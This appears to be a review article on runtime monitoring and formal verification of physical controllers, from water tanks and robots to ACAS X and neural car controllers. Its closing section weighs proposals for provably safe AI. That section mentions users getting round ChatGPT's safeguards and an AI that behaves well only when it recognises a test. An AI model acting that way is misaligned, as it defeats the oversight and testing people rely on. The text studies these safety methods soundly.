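The correct model also has to stay correct. If the valve works perfectly for an hour, the program removes the models with the higher inflow, so it no longer has the model that fits if the valve later wears out.

At least one action also has to be safe in all remaining models, which is harder to satisfy when more models remain. If one model has a parked lorry ahead of the car and another has a tailgating van that can't stop in time, driving on is unsafe in the first and braking is unsafe in the second.

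Cautious behaviour can also keep the program from learning anything. A tank with both valves shut stays at the same level in all three models, so the program cannot tell them apart from the readings. Fulton and Platzer therefore describe a second version of the algorithm, which sometimes requires an action that separates the models. They prove that the probability of eliminating the wrong models approaches 1, provided that every state offers a safe action that distinguishes each wrong model from the right one. This is a strong condition. For example, the controller must not let water into a full tank, so it cannot test the inlet valve until the level has dropped.

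The candidates come from what the paper calls verification-preserving model updates, which change a model and its proof together so that the new model is already verified. One update adds a disturbance term to the equations and tightens the controller's tests to match, another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and a third learns simple equations of motion from recorded data. Most of this work happens before deployment because computing new proofs takes too long to do while driving.

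Fulton and Platzer tried the algorithm in two simulations:

- *Cruise control.* A car follows another one, and an unknown factor scales its acceleration. The factor changes between episodes but not within one. Over 1,000 training episodes the new algorithm never crashed, and it avoided 204 crashes that occurred with the researchers' earlier method, which worked from a single model. It also collected more reward.
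- *Intersection and crosswalk.* A car first crosses an intersection with another car in it and then meets a pedestrian, who may stay on the pavement or step into the road. The program restores the full set of models when it moves from one task to the next.

Restoring the full set also helps with valves that wear out, if the program does it often enough. In the cruise control experiment, the researchers made sure that the simulated world matched one of the candidates, so the result shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but not how often the assumption would hold on a real road. They also translated the monitors into Python by hand and simplified continuous time into steps, though they point out that a verified way to translate them exists.

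### Sensors without an error bound

Everything so far needs a known bound such as u or δ. Suppose a camera and a neural network replace the float that measures the tank's level. Most readings are within 0.05 litres of the true level, but a reflection on the glass may produce a reading of 0.3 litres when the tank is almost full. The only error bound that always holds is then about as large as the tank, which is too large to be useful.

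Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, keep the tight bound as an assumption and estimate, while the system runs, how likely it is to hold. They work with neural network controllers and verify them by computing an enclosure of all the states that the model can reach, not with dL. Their method has three steps:

1. *Verify under explicit assumptions.* These concern the starting state, the equations of motion and the sensor errors. The researchers divide the possible values into small boxes, verify each box separately, and use the boxes that pass as the assumption.
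2. *Build a confidence monitor for each assumption.* It takes the observations so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the assumption holds.
3. *Combine the numbers.* The simplest way is to multiply them. If one monitor returns 0.9 and the other 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.72.

A monitor's confidence is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that when the monitor returns 0.8, the assumption holds 80 per cent of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues correct each monitor on recorded data where they know whether the assumption held. They then measure the average gap between the monitor's confidence and how often the assumption held. They measure the largest overestimate separately, because a monitor that is too pessimistic causes false alarms, while one that is too optimistic misses real violations.

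The verification matters for the second of these measures. The system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the chance of safety is at least as high as the chance that the assumptions hold. It follows (Theorem 7 in the paper) that if the combined monitor overestimates the chance that the assumptions hold by at most e, it also overestimates the chance of safety by at most e. With e = 0.05 and a confidence of 0.95, the probability of safety is at least 0.90.

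A bound on the average gap also requires that the model account for most of the real system's safe behaviour and that a violated assumption usually lead to failure. Otherwise the monitor would report low confidence in a system that is working well. The bounds for multiplying two monitors' confidences also assume that the two assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known. The researchers found this to be approximately true in their own cases.

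The experiments tested the method on a car that has to get up a hill, a standard test problem for learning controllers, and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Each system has two assumptions and two monitors. The table gives the errors in predicting whether the system would succeed, averaged over 20 splits of the data. A negative overestimate means the monitor was too pessimistic throughout.

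| Monitor | Car: average gap | Car: largest overestimate | Vehicle: average gap | Vehicle: largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Product, squared | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

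The product is clearly better than either monitor alone and, unlike logistic regression, needs no data in which both monitors ran together. Logistic regression removed the overestimate for the car but not for the vehicle. Squaring the product makes it more cautious, which worked for the vehicle, but it more than doubled the average gap.

These are still large errors for a safety device. An overestimate of 0.18 means that when the product is 0.9, the real chance of success may be only 0.72. Given one moment that led to success and one that led to failure, the product was higher for the successful one about 78 per cent of the time for the car and 82 per cent for the vehicle. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The product is useful as an early warning, but it falls far short of proving safety.

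The probability, like the error bounds fitted to test runs, applies only under the conditions in which the engineers collected the data, so new lighting around the tank's camera could invalidate it. Calibrating the monitor also requires a second instrument to record the tank's true level during the tests.

In return, the engineer gets a way to decide when to stop trusting the theorem. A hard bound builds that decision into the monitor, but with a confidence the engineer has to pick a threshold below which the fallback takes over. If the threshold is 0.9 and the monitor overestimates by up to 0.05, the machine may keep running when its chance of staying safe is only 85 per cent. A threshold of 0.99 lowers the risk, but if the camera's images rarely allow that much confidence, the tank would be draining most of the day.

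## What happened when verified controllers met real robots and independently built systems?

In most of the tests described so far, the same researchers wrote the model and the simulator they checked it against. A real robot, another group's simulator, or a product someone else designed is a harder test.

### From a proof to a small robot

VeriPhy is the chain of tools, mentioned earlier, that turns a verified dL model into machine code. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, tried it on a GoPiGo3, a small robot with a Raspberry Pi computer, which drives straight towards an obstacle. With d for the distance to the obstacle and V for the top speed, the model is

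```
ctrl:   ( ?(d ≥ ε·V); v := *; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V)  ∪  v := 0 );  t := 0
plant:  { d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε }
```

The robot may drive only if it cannot reach the obstacle before the controller next runs. Otherwise it must stop. In the model, its speed can change instantly, which is nearly true of a robot that drives at 25 cm/s at most and needs about 2.5 cm to stop.

From the model, VeriPhy generates a program that wraps around any controller. The wrapper passes on the controller's command if the controller monitor accepts it, and otherwise sets the speed to zero. The links between the model and the moving robot don't all have the same support:

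| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The model is safe | proof in KeYmaera X, rechecked by a separate verified program |
| The monitors keep any controller within the model | proof in KeYmaera X |
| 32-bit interval arithmetic never accepts what exact arithmetic would reject | proof in Isabelle/HOL |
| The wrapper program implements the monitors | proof in HOL4, another general-purpose prover |
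| The machine code matches the wrapper program | verified compiler for the programming language CakeML |
| Arithmetic facts used in the proofs | trust in an external solver |
| Definitions copied by hand from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 | trust |
| The controller cannot overwrite the wrapper's memory | trust |
| Sensor and motor drivers | trust |
| The physics | model monitor, while the robot drives |

The chain also relies on the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, and on a short parser that reads the proofs. It doesn't rely on the core of KeYmaera X, because the verified checker rechecks the exported proof, which takes 6.5 seconds for the robot. The theorem about the machine code doesn't cover runs in which the program runs out of memory.

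The guarantee is weakest where it relies on the drivers. The theorem assumes that the sensor returns the exact distance, but the robot's laser sensor was off by up to 3 cm and detected obstacles about 94 per cent of the time, so the assumption was false. The researchers added a safety margin of about 3 cm to cover the sensor's error and the stopping distance, which was sensible engineering but not part of the proof.

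In the experiments, the robot started 75 cm from the obstacle and drove at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. One control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the distance sensor had only a Python driver. With a maximum cycle time ε of 0.22 s and a top speed V of 25 cm/s, the robot has to stop once the distance is below 5.5 cm. The researchers tested a correct controller and a faulty one that jumped to top speed near the obstacle. The wrapper overrode the faulty controller at about 4.6 cm, and the robot came to rest at about 2.6 cm. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, and when the obstacle came closer, the robot stopped before touching it.

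The moving obstacles are interesting because the model has none. In the model the distance can only shrink, and only at the robot's own speed. The model monitor still raised no alarm about an obstacle that moved away, because VeriPhy checks much less than the equation d′ = −v:

```
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε  ∧  d⁺ ≥ v·(ε − t⁺)
```

This condition comes from the invariant in the safety proof and doesn't include the earlier distance d. If the robot drives at 25 cm/s and the next reading comes after 0.2 seconds, the new distance only has to be at least 0.5 cm, so a drop from 70 cm to 10 cm in one cycle would pass.

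Such a loose check avoids false alarms. Bohrer and colleagues also argue that the lack of excessive alarms helps validate the model, but this argument is weak here because a robot could deviate far from the equation without triggering an alarm.

The check also can't detect an obstacle that the sensor misses, because a missed obstacle only makes the measured distance longer. If the 94 per cent applies to every reading and misses are independent, a sensor taking five readings a second misses the obstacle about once every three seconds, or once every 75 cm at top speed. A miss at 5 cm would let the robot drive another 5.5 cm.

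If the model monitor raises an alarm, the wrapper leaves its control loop and runs the user's own fallback code, which may be unverified. The researchers triggered such alarms only in simulation, with large sensor errors and with an obstacle that deliberately drives at the robot. It isn't clear how these runs ended, because the paper's text credits the fallback with keeping the robot safe, but the plot caption describes the runs as collisions caused by the environment.

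The paper plots four situations for the real robot but gives no alarm rates for it. The trial shows that the generated code runs fast enough on cheap hardware and that the wrapper catches a faulty controller, but not how the robot would perform over weeks of driving around furniture. Bohrer and colleagues also generated wrappers for a train controller and for a vehicle that accelerates gradually, but they tried only the simplest wrapper on hardware.

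### A car with one metre of tolerance

The GoPiGo3 drove in a straight line and changed speed almost instantly. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) covers a car that steers and accelerates. The car follows a plan made of straight lines and circular arcs, and each waypoint gives a position, a curvature and a speed range. The safety condition requires the car to stay within a fixed tolerance of the planned path and obey the speed limits at the waypoints.

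The theorem does not cover whether the path leads into a wall, because an unverified planner chooses the waypoints and the proof does not check them. Because the proof leaves obstacles to the planner, it needs no assumptions about how many there are or how they move. The researchers also proved that the car can always drive the rest of the way to its waypoint, so a car that stays parked does not satisfy the theorem.

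The tolerance widens every arc into a curved strip to cover both imperfect steering and the difference between real cars and the simple equations. It does not cover sensor errors, so the guarantees hold only for perfect sensing.

The researchers ran the test in AirSim, a driving simulator built by other developers, whose physics they knew only in part. They set the tolerance to 1 metre and compared several drivers. A bang-bang controller steers either hard left or hard right. A PD controller, which they tried at several speed settings, steers more strongly the further the car is from its planned position and direction. Amateur human drivers served as a baseline. The table shows the share of checks that the model monitor rejected, with the average speed in brackets.

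| Course | Bang-bang | PD, slowest setting | PD, fastest setting | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, medium turns | 36.8% (4.3 m/s) | 8.2% (6.3 m/s) | 14% (12.6 m/s) | 41.3% (9.9 m/s) |
| Tight turns | 18.6% (3.8 m/s) | 4.0% (4.0 m/s) | 11% (4.7 m/s) | 21.1% (9.7 m/s) |
| Clover, wide fast curves | did not finish | 66% (29.5 m/s) | 66% (29.5 m/s) | 48% (28.9 m/s) |

The controller monitor rejected far fewer decisions, between 0.1 and 4.7 per cent. So the controllers mostly made choices that the proof covers, but the car then often moved in ways that the model rules out. Bohrer and colleagues attribute this to their model being simpler than AirSim's physics.

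On the course with tight turns, the fastest PD setting was about 19 per cent faster than the slowest, but its rejection rate was almost three times as high.

The researchers report no safety violations in any run and conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. This conclusion is fair for the PD controllers on the first two courses. On the clover course, the model monitor rejected two out of three checks, so the theorem did not apply for most of that drive and the car was safe for other reasons. The fallback is to brake at the maximum rate, and a car that did this after every rejection could hardly have averaged 29.5 m/s, so the fallback may not have been applied every time.

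Full braking is a crude response to a small deviation. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2021) designed a monitor that checks short-term and long-term safety separately. The car may temporarily leave the long-term safe region if it stays safe in the short term, and a second controller steers it back. They tested this in a racing-car simulator, where the car had to avoid obstacles and the edge of the track.

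### An army vehicle that did not fit its model

This line of work came closest to field use with a Polaris MRZR, an off-road vehicle that a US Army research centre had equipped to drive itself. Its existing path-following controller was slow and did not always follow complicated paths accurately. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, wanted to replace that controller with a neural network inside a verified wrapper.

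Their task is harder than staying near a path because the vehicle has to reach a waypoint with the right heading. Whether it can do so depends on where it starts. A vehicle two metres to the left of the waypoint that already faces the right way usually can't get there, because its turning circle is too large.

The proof defines a set of safe states, from which the waypoint is still within reach. It shows that a safe steering command keeps the vehicle in this set for the chosen time, and that every safe state has a safe command unless the vehicle has already reached the waypoint. The proof took several months, and the researchers believed it was the largest safety proof ever done in KeYmaera X.

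The model behind it is very simple, though. It treats the vehicle as a point on flat ground, and assumes that the steering angle changes instantly and the controller can act at any moment. The second result also guarantees only that some command is safe for some positive length of time, which could be shorter than a real computer's control cycle. This is the weakness of event-triggered models described earlier.

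The network learned to drive in a simulator with a slightly more detailed vehicle, which has two wheels and a model of how tyres grip the ground, but still steers instantly. There it reached more than 99 per cent of randomly chosen feasible waypoints, and the verified wrapper worked too. On the real MRZR, two things went wrong:

- *The vehicle.* Its controls responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated ones, so the network drove badly.
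- *The planner.* The unverified planner sent waypoints that the proof did not count as feasible. In dL terms, the precondition was often false. The researchers found that their definition of a feasible waypoint was too strict, so they relaxed it, proved the theorem again and retrained the network.

To fix the driving, they trained another network in a much more detailed simulator, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University had calibrated to the MRZR. The Army's evaluators reported that, on the real vehicle, this network stayed closer to the planned path than the old controller and drove more smoothly around obstacles, although it sometimes accelerated too hard and felt like "a student driver". The researchers call these reports anecdotal and give no measurements of how far the vehicle strayed from its path.

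But the network drove the real MRZR without the verified wrapper. The wrapper was derived from the simple model, and the MRZR doesn't behave enough like that model for the wrapper to be usable. A monitor based on instant steering would probably raise an alarm whenever the driver turned the wheel.

The obvious fix is a proof for a better model with several wheels, friction, delays and uneven ground. Kopylov and colleagues doubt that their method could produce one, because they had to find the invariants and simplify the arithmetic by hand before a solver could handle it. They hoped that neural networks might help to find some of the missing pieces. Their own network's estimate of the region from which the vehicle can still reach the waypoint was wider than the proved region, which suggests that even the relaxed definition may be stricter than necessary.

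### Checking advice that somebody else designed

The robots and cars above all had monitors made for them, but a proof can also be used to evaluate a system that someone else built. ACAS X is the US Federal Aviation Administration's planned successor to TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large passenger aircraft have to carry. It warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them, for example, to climb or descend. Its developers did not use dL. They computed its advice in advance and stored it in a large table.

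As part of the development of ACAS X, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out the relative positions and speeds at which each piece of advice is safe, and proved these regions correct in dL (*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). Anyone can then check whether a given situation lies in the safe region for the advice ACAS X gives there.

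In a simplified example, two aircraft are at the same altitude and must be at least 100 feet apart vertically when they pass each other. The pilot needs 5 seconds to react and then climbs at 25 feet per second. Climbing 100 feet takes 4 seconds, so the advice "climb" is safe if at least 9 seconds remain. If the table first gives that advice with 8 seconds left, the aircraft pass only 75 feet apart.

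When the researchers made this comparison with the then-current version of ACAS X, they found cases where its advice conflicted with their theorem. They present this as showing that formal methods help make ACAS X safe, and suggest using the same regions to examine other collision avoidance systems.

A conflict shows that the advice has no proof, but the advice may still be safe. The table may contain a real mistake, or the proof's assumptions may be more pessimistic than necessary, for example about how quickly pilots react. In the example above, the late advice is safe if the pilot reacts within 4 seconds instead of 5. Somebody who knows the system has to look at each case. A list of conflicting situations also doesn't show how often aircraft get into them.

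Agreement with the theorem guarantees safety only under the theorem's assumptions. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, a longer account of the work, again make the regions depend on a precise set of assumptions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X for severely restricting how the other aircraft may fly. In the example, the other aircraft stays level. If it also climbs at 25 feet per second, the two aircraft remain at the same altitude however early the advice comes. Their title describes the encounter as a game, in which the advice has to withstand the other aircraft's choices.

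### A brake that speeds the car up

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) also studies a system built by others, and it reports detailed numbers. The ABZ 2025 conference on formal methods had set a challenge consisting of a written specification of a self-driving car on a motorway, together with highway-env, an existing simulator in which a neural network learns to drive the car.

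They first proved a dL model safe for a single lane. The car's controller runs at irregular intervals, at most ε apart, and the braking force may vary from moment to moment. The car ahead can brake as hard as B at any time, while the controlled car can only count on braking at b. Let x and v be the position and speed of the controlled car, c and w those of the car ahead, and L the length of a car. The controlled car can still avoid a crash by braking if

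```
x + v²/(2b) + L  <  c + w²/(2B)
```

In words, if both cars braked now, they would stop with more than a car's length between their positions. At 30 m/s, with b = 3 m/s² and B = 5 m/s², the rear car needs 150 metres to stop and the front car 90, so the gap has to be more than 60 metres plus L. If the rear car coasts for one second until its next decision, it needs another 30 metres. If both cars had equally strong brakes, the 60 metres would not be needed.

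KeYmaera X proved the theorem in about 15 seconds once the proof script was complete. The theorem holds for journeys of any length. The researchers also proved a similar theorem for a controlled car with another car behind it.

The network chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating. Besides monitoring each choice on the road, engineers can check the network before the car drives. A program called NCubeV searches every situation the invariant covers for one where the controller monitor would reject the network's choice. If it finds none, the safety theorem applies to the network without a monitor.

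Before starting the search, the researchers discovered that the simulator did not follow its specification. In the specification, the action "brake" slows the car. In the simulator's default setting, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed to match the target. If the car drives at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "braking" changes the target to 15, and the car accelerates. The theorem did not apply to the networks supplied with the challenge, so the researchers trained a new one with a different setting, in which the actions set the acceleration directly.

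Even that setting is easy to get wrong. The simulator expects the smallest and largest acceleration, and if a user lists all three values, it uses the first two as its limits without warning. With −5, 0 and 5, the limits would be −5 and 0, so the car could never accelerate.

The new network drove without crashes in the default simulation, but NCubeV found 14,917 regions of situations in which the network made a choice that the proof does not allow. The researchers then started the simulator from examples in these regions to look for actual crashes. They also trained a second, smaller network under harsher conditions, in which other cars had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop in each control cycle and most runs began in situations where a crash was still avoidable.

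| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a forbidden choice | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time for the search | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes found in normal simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

These crashes come from a targeted search, so their counts are not crash rates. The columns aren't directly comparable either, because the second search covered up to five cars and assumed full braking power. The second network had completed 1,000 randomly chosen drives behind a hard-braking car without a crash, which would have convinced many people that it was safe, but the search found thousands of crashes in less than two hours.

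The first network failed more visibly. In 1,000 test drives in which the car ahead made an emergency stop and the controlled car had only its weakest permitted brakes, it crashed 996 times. The researchers trace this to the training environment:

- Simulated drivers hardly ever braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn about emergency stops.
- The simulated car always had its full braking power, although the specification allows weaker brakes.
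- The simulated drives probably started from only a small part of the possible situations.

The same network had no crashes in the same 1,000 drives when a monitor replaced its forbidden choices with braking. It also had none with a shield, which instead let it use its next-best permitted choice. Both the monitor and the shield used the verified conditions, but in ordinary Python code without VeriPhy's guarantees for the machine code.

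The proof does not fully cover this result either. The shield is supposed to compare every movement with the model and rely on the theorem only when the two agree. The simulator disagreed with the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most situations. The researchers therefore checked only whether the current situation satisfied the invariant, and they had to loosen the speed limits in that check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside its own permitted range. These changes are reasonable for keeping the shield working, but they remove part of the evidence that the theorem applies.

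In 181 of the second network's normal-traffic cases and 40 of the hard-braking ones, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop immediately, which is impossible according to the theorem. The cause was the simulator's time steps. In the earlier example, Euler's method placed an accelerating car behind its true position and missed a collision. The same method places a braking car ahead of its true position, so it can show a collision that would not happen.

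If the simulator uses Euler's method with ten steps per second, a car braking from 30 m/s travels 1.5 metres too far before it stops, and a car ahead braking from 10 m/s travels 0.5 metres too far. The gap between them ends up a metre too short, which can cause a crash that would not happen on a road. With 100 steps per second, the gap is 10 centimetres too short. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes caused by the network's choices remained.

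So the model was right about the time steps. On other points, nothing comparable settles whether the model or the simulator is right. Prebet and colleagues acknowledge that they always treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong, and that this won't always be justified. They could appeal to a written specification, which many projects do not have. None of this involved a real car, and the proof for the network also assumes that cars further ahead are never slower than those behind them, which would be false where cars approach the back of an ordinary traffic jam.

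### Where the mismatches appeared

None of these studies followed a verified controller through months of everyday use, and no other account of such use was found. The MRZR came closest, but the network drove it without the verified wrapper. The evidence from real hardware with the full chain therefore consists of short drives by a toy-sized robot.

| System | Simulated or physical | What failed to match | Consequence |
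|---|---|---|---|
| GoPiGo3 robot with VeriPhy | physical, with extra simulations | sensor errors and missed obstacles; moving obstacles | added safety margin outside the proof; the robot stopped in time |
| Waypoint-following car | simulated in AirSim | car physics more complicated than arcs with a 1-metre tolerance | model monitor rejected 4 to 66% of checks; no safety violations reported |
| MRZR off-road vehicle | simulated, then physical | slow and inaccurate controls; waypoints outside the precondition | new network and relaxed definition; no verified wrapper on the vehicle |
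| ACAS X | analysis of the real system's advice | some advice outside the regions proved safe | individual cases that need a closer look |
| Neural motorway car | simulated in highway-env | meaning of "brake", braking power, behaviour of traffic, size of time steps | thousands of crashes found; retrained network still unsafe; weakened model check |

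## What does this imply for AI systems meant to be safe by proof?

The motorway car had one narrow job, yet "brake" meant different things in the model and the simulator. Some AI researchers want safety proofs for far more general systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the most detailed version of this proposal.

Advocates of provably safe AI argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers may miss a serious failure, as when users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. Test results are also a reliable guide only if the system meets similar situations in use. A system that recognizes when it is being tested could behave well only during tests.

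### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its environment. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety, and where possible it should allow too much rather than too little.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
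- The verifier shows that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The water tank example already has a world model (the plant), a specification (0 ≤ x ≤ m) and a verifier (KeYmaera X). As in the AI proposal, the guarantee holds only relative to the model. In the AI proposal, however, the plant may have to include hospitals, markets or a whole population.

For each component, they rank the possible approaches by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

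| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained simulator that nobody can inspect | impressions of human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against their own models | ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | standard set of tests |
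| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | handwritten formulas for limited properties | tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | logical formulas in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | automated search for failures from the outside |
| 5 | none, because the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written parts that humans have audited | search that also uses the system's internal states |
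| 6 | | handwritten formulas for comprehensive safety | search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in every context | search with both of these features |
| 8 | | | search that also shows how much remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

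Dalrymple and colleagues consider only verifier levels 8 to 10 strong enough. The tank proof reaches level 9, and probably 10, because a person can follow it. Its specification is at level 3.

The world model is harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, which seems generous because the equation x′ = f comes from an engineer's judgment rather than a verified derivation. Even with such a derivation, only measurements could show whether the model fits the real tank.

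A high level in one component also doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 10 proof about a level 1 world model establishes a result only about a simulator that nobody understands.

The proposal does not depend on how developers built the AI, because a verifier can check each output instead of the system that produced it. A controller monitor likewise checks the chosen flow, not the code that chose it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect checking outputs to be easier in many domains. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They argue this in a position paper and do not test it experimentally.

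### Actions that come with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would require an AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. People would not need to understand the AI, only to trust the program that checks the proof. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one can be extremely hard, and Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker takes a few hundred lines of code. KeYmaera X works similarly, with tactics that search for a proof and a small core that checks it.

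For the tank, with m = 1 and ε = 2, the AI might request a flow of 0.2 litres per second at a level of 0.5 and attach the calculation 0.5 + 0.2·2 = 0.9 ≤ 1. The checker would accept this request but reject a flow of 0.3, since 0.5 + 0.3·2 = 1.1 > 1.

Tegmark and Omohundro also want the chain of proofs to include the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the plan would give sensors, memory and processors proofs based on physics, and that a built-in protocol would reveal tampering. The reason is that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Such proofs would cover some of what VeriPhy, the tool chain for the small robot, assumes without proof.

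Tegmark and Omohundro call their plan the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They also claim that physical, digital and social systems can all be modeled precisely. This second claim is the most doubtful part of the argument, since the checker can only apply the model it has.

### A neural network with a proof

The nearest working example is *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), which combines dL with network verification to prove that some neural network controllers are safe for journeys of any length. dL's proof rules are not suited to networks with hundreds of units, and network verifiers can't handle motion over unlimited time, so the method uses each for a different part of the proof, as in the motorway study. An engineer proves a permissive controller safe in KeYmaera X,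 and a network verifier checks that the network's choices pass the resulting controller monitor wherever the loop invariant holds.

To justify extending the safety theorem to the network, the researchers define a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network. They can then write the claim about the network as an ordinary dL safety formula.

The main example is one car following another. Let d be the gap, v the speed at which it closes, and B the braking strength. The invariant requires that the car can still stop in time, v² ≤ 2Bd. The monitor lets the car coast only if it could still stop after one more cycle of length ε, v² < 2B(d − v·ε).

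The researchers use ε = 0.1 and B = 100. At d = 5 and v = 25, the invariant holds (625 ≤ 1,000). Coasting for one cycle would shrink the gap to 2.5 and break the invariant (625 > 500), so the network has to brake. One of their networks made the wrong choice near this state, and the simulated car crashed.

The monitor contains squared terms, but fast neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions. NCubeV, the researchers' program from the motorway study, therefore encloses each curve between straight lines and splits the problem into cases for an existing verifier. It rechecks every suspected failure against the original formula, so it reports only real failures.

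| System | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 2 or 4 layers of 64 units | larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs; after retraining, safe except at very small gaps | 47 to 300 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance for aircraft, with the other aircraft in level flight | 6 layers of 45 units, for eight kinds of previous advice | safe in two cases, unsafe in six | about 20 minutes for each safe case, 3.7 to 5.5 hours for each unsafe one |
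| Zeppelin avoiding obstacles in gusts | one network | unsafe in large parts of the input space | 4.1 hours |

For the car, the researchers retrained the larger network by starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds of retraining, the network failed only at gaps below 0.08, which an emergency brake can handle.

The Zeppelin network had flown for 30,000 time steps without a crash. It failed only for certain sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in its random test weather. In one of the aircraft cases, the network advised a climb and then a descent, and six seconds later the two aircraft were dangerously close.

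The researchers also tried four programs that simulate the network and the car's motion together, and only one proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the car is safe for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009 per cent of the situations that NCubeV covered.

All of this is tested, but only on models. The theorem for the retrained car still depends on several physical assumptions:

- The car ahead drives at a constant speed. If it brakes, the theorem no longer applies. (The motorway study later allowed for braking.)
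- The braking strength is 100. In metres per second squared that would be ten times gravity, and at a closing speed of 25 the modelled car stops within 3.1 metres. A car that brakes at 5 needs 62.5, so its network would have to pass a new check with the real value.
- The gap stays between 0 and 100, because the verification covers only this range. The dL model enforces the range with a test that drops all other runs. If the car falls 101 behind, the network may do anything, including racing back into range too fast to stop.
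- The sensors are exact, and the network calculates with exact real numbers.

The aircraft result holds only if the other aircraft neither climbs nor descends. A partial search without this restriction found failures even in the two safe cases.

The largest verified networks had 270 units, while large language models have millions. Having the verifier check an AI's outputs one by one avoids this limit but still requires a world model.

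### Can a proof reach the physical world?

The philosopher James Fetzer raised the basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He pointed out that "program" can mean an abstract object, like a formula, that we can prove theorems about, or something that causes a physical computer to behave in a certain way. How the computer behaves depends on its circuits, and only experience can show whether these work as assumed. A proof about the physical machine therefore always has premises that cannot be proved.

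This is correct, and Mitsch and Platzer likewise point out that nobody can prove that a real tank fits its model. But it applies equally to a pocket calculator, which most people rightly trust. The important practical question is whether people can test the remaining premises well. Manufacturers can test a processor billions of times under controlled conditions, but nobody can test a country's economy that way.

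Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objects that a proof based on current physics may lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. This reply seems sufficient, since Newton's mechanics still works for cars and water tanks even though physicists have replaced it as a fundamental theory.

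The objection about missing models is more serious. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, software could hardly get accurate enough data about the starting state to prove strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he notes that scientists don't know what much of human RNA does and compares the modelling task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

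Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

### The proponents' replies

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million and ten steps per second, this bound is about 96 per cent for an hour but only 42 per cent for a day. Somebody also has to justify the value of p, and the tank's error bounds raised the same difficulty.

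One proposal is to model people by listing everything they might do and requiring safety in every case, without assigning probabilities. dL treats pedestrians this way, allowing them to walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s, and the proofs for ground robots show that the approach works for motion. It is less clear what the list should contain for a chatbot, because no advice would be safe if users could react to it in any way.

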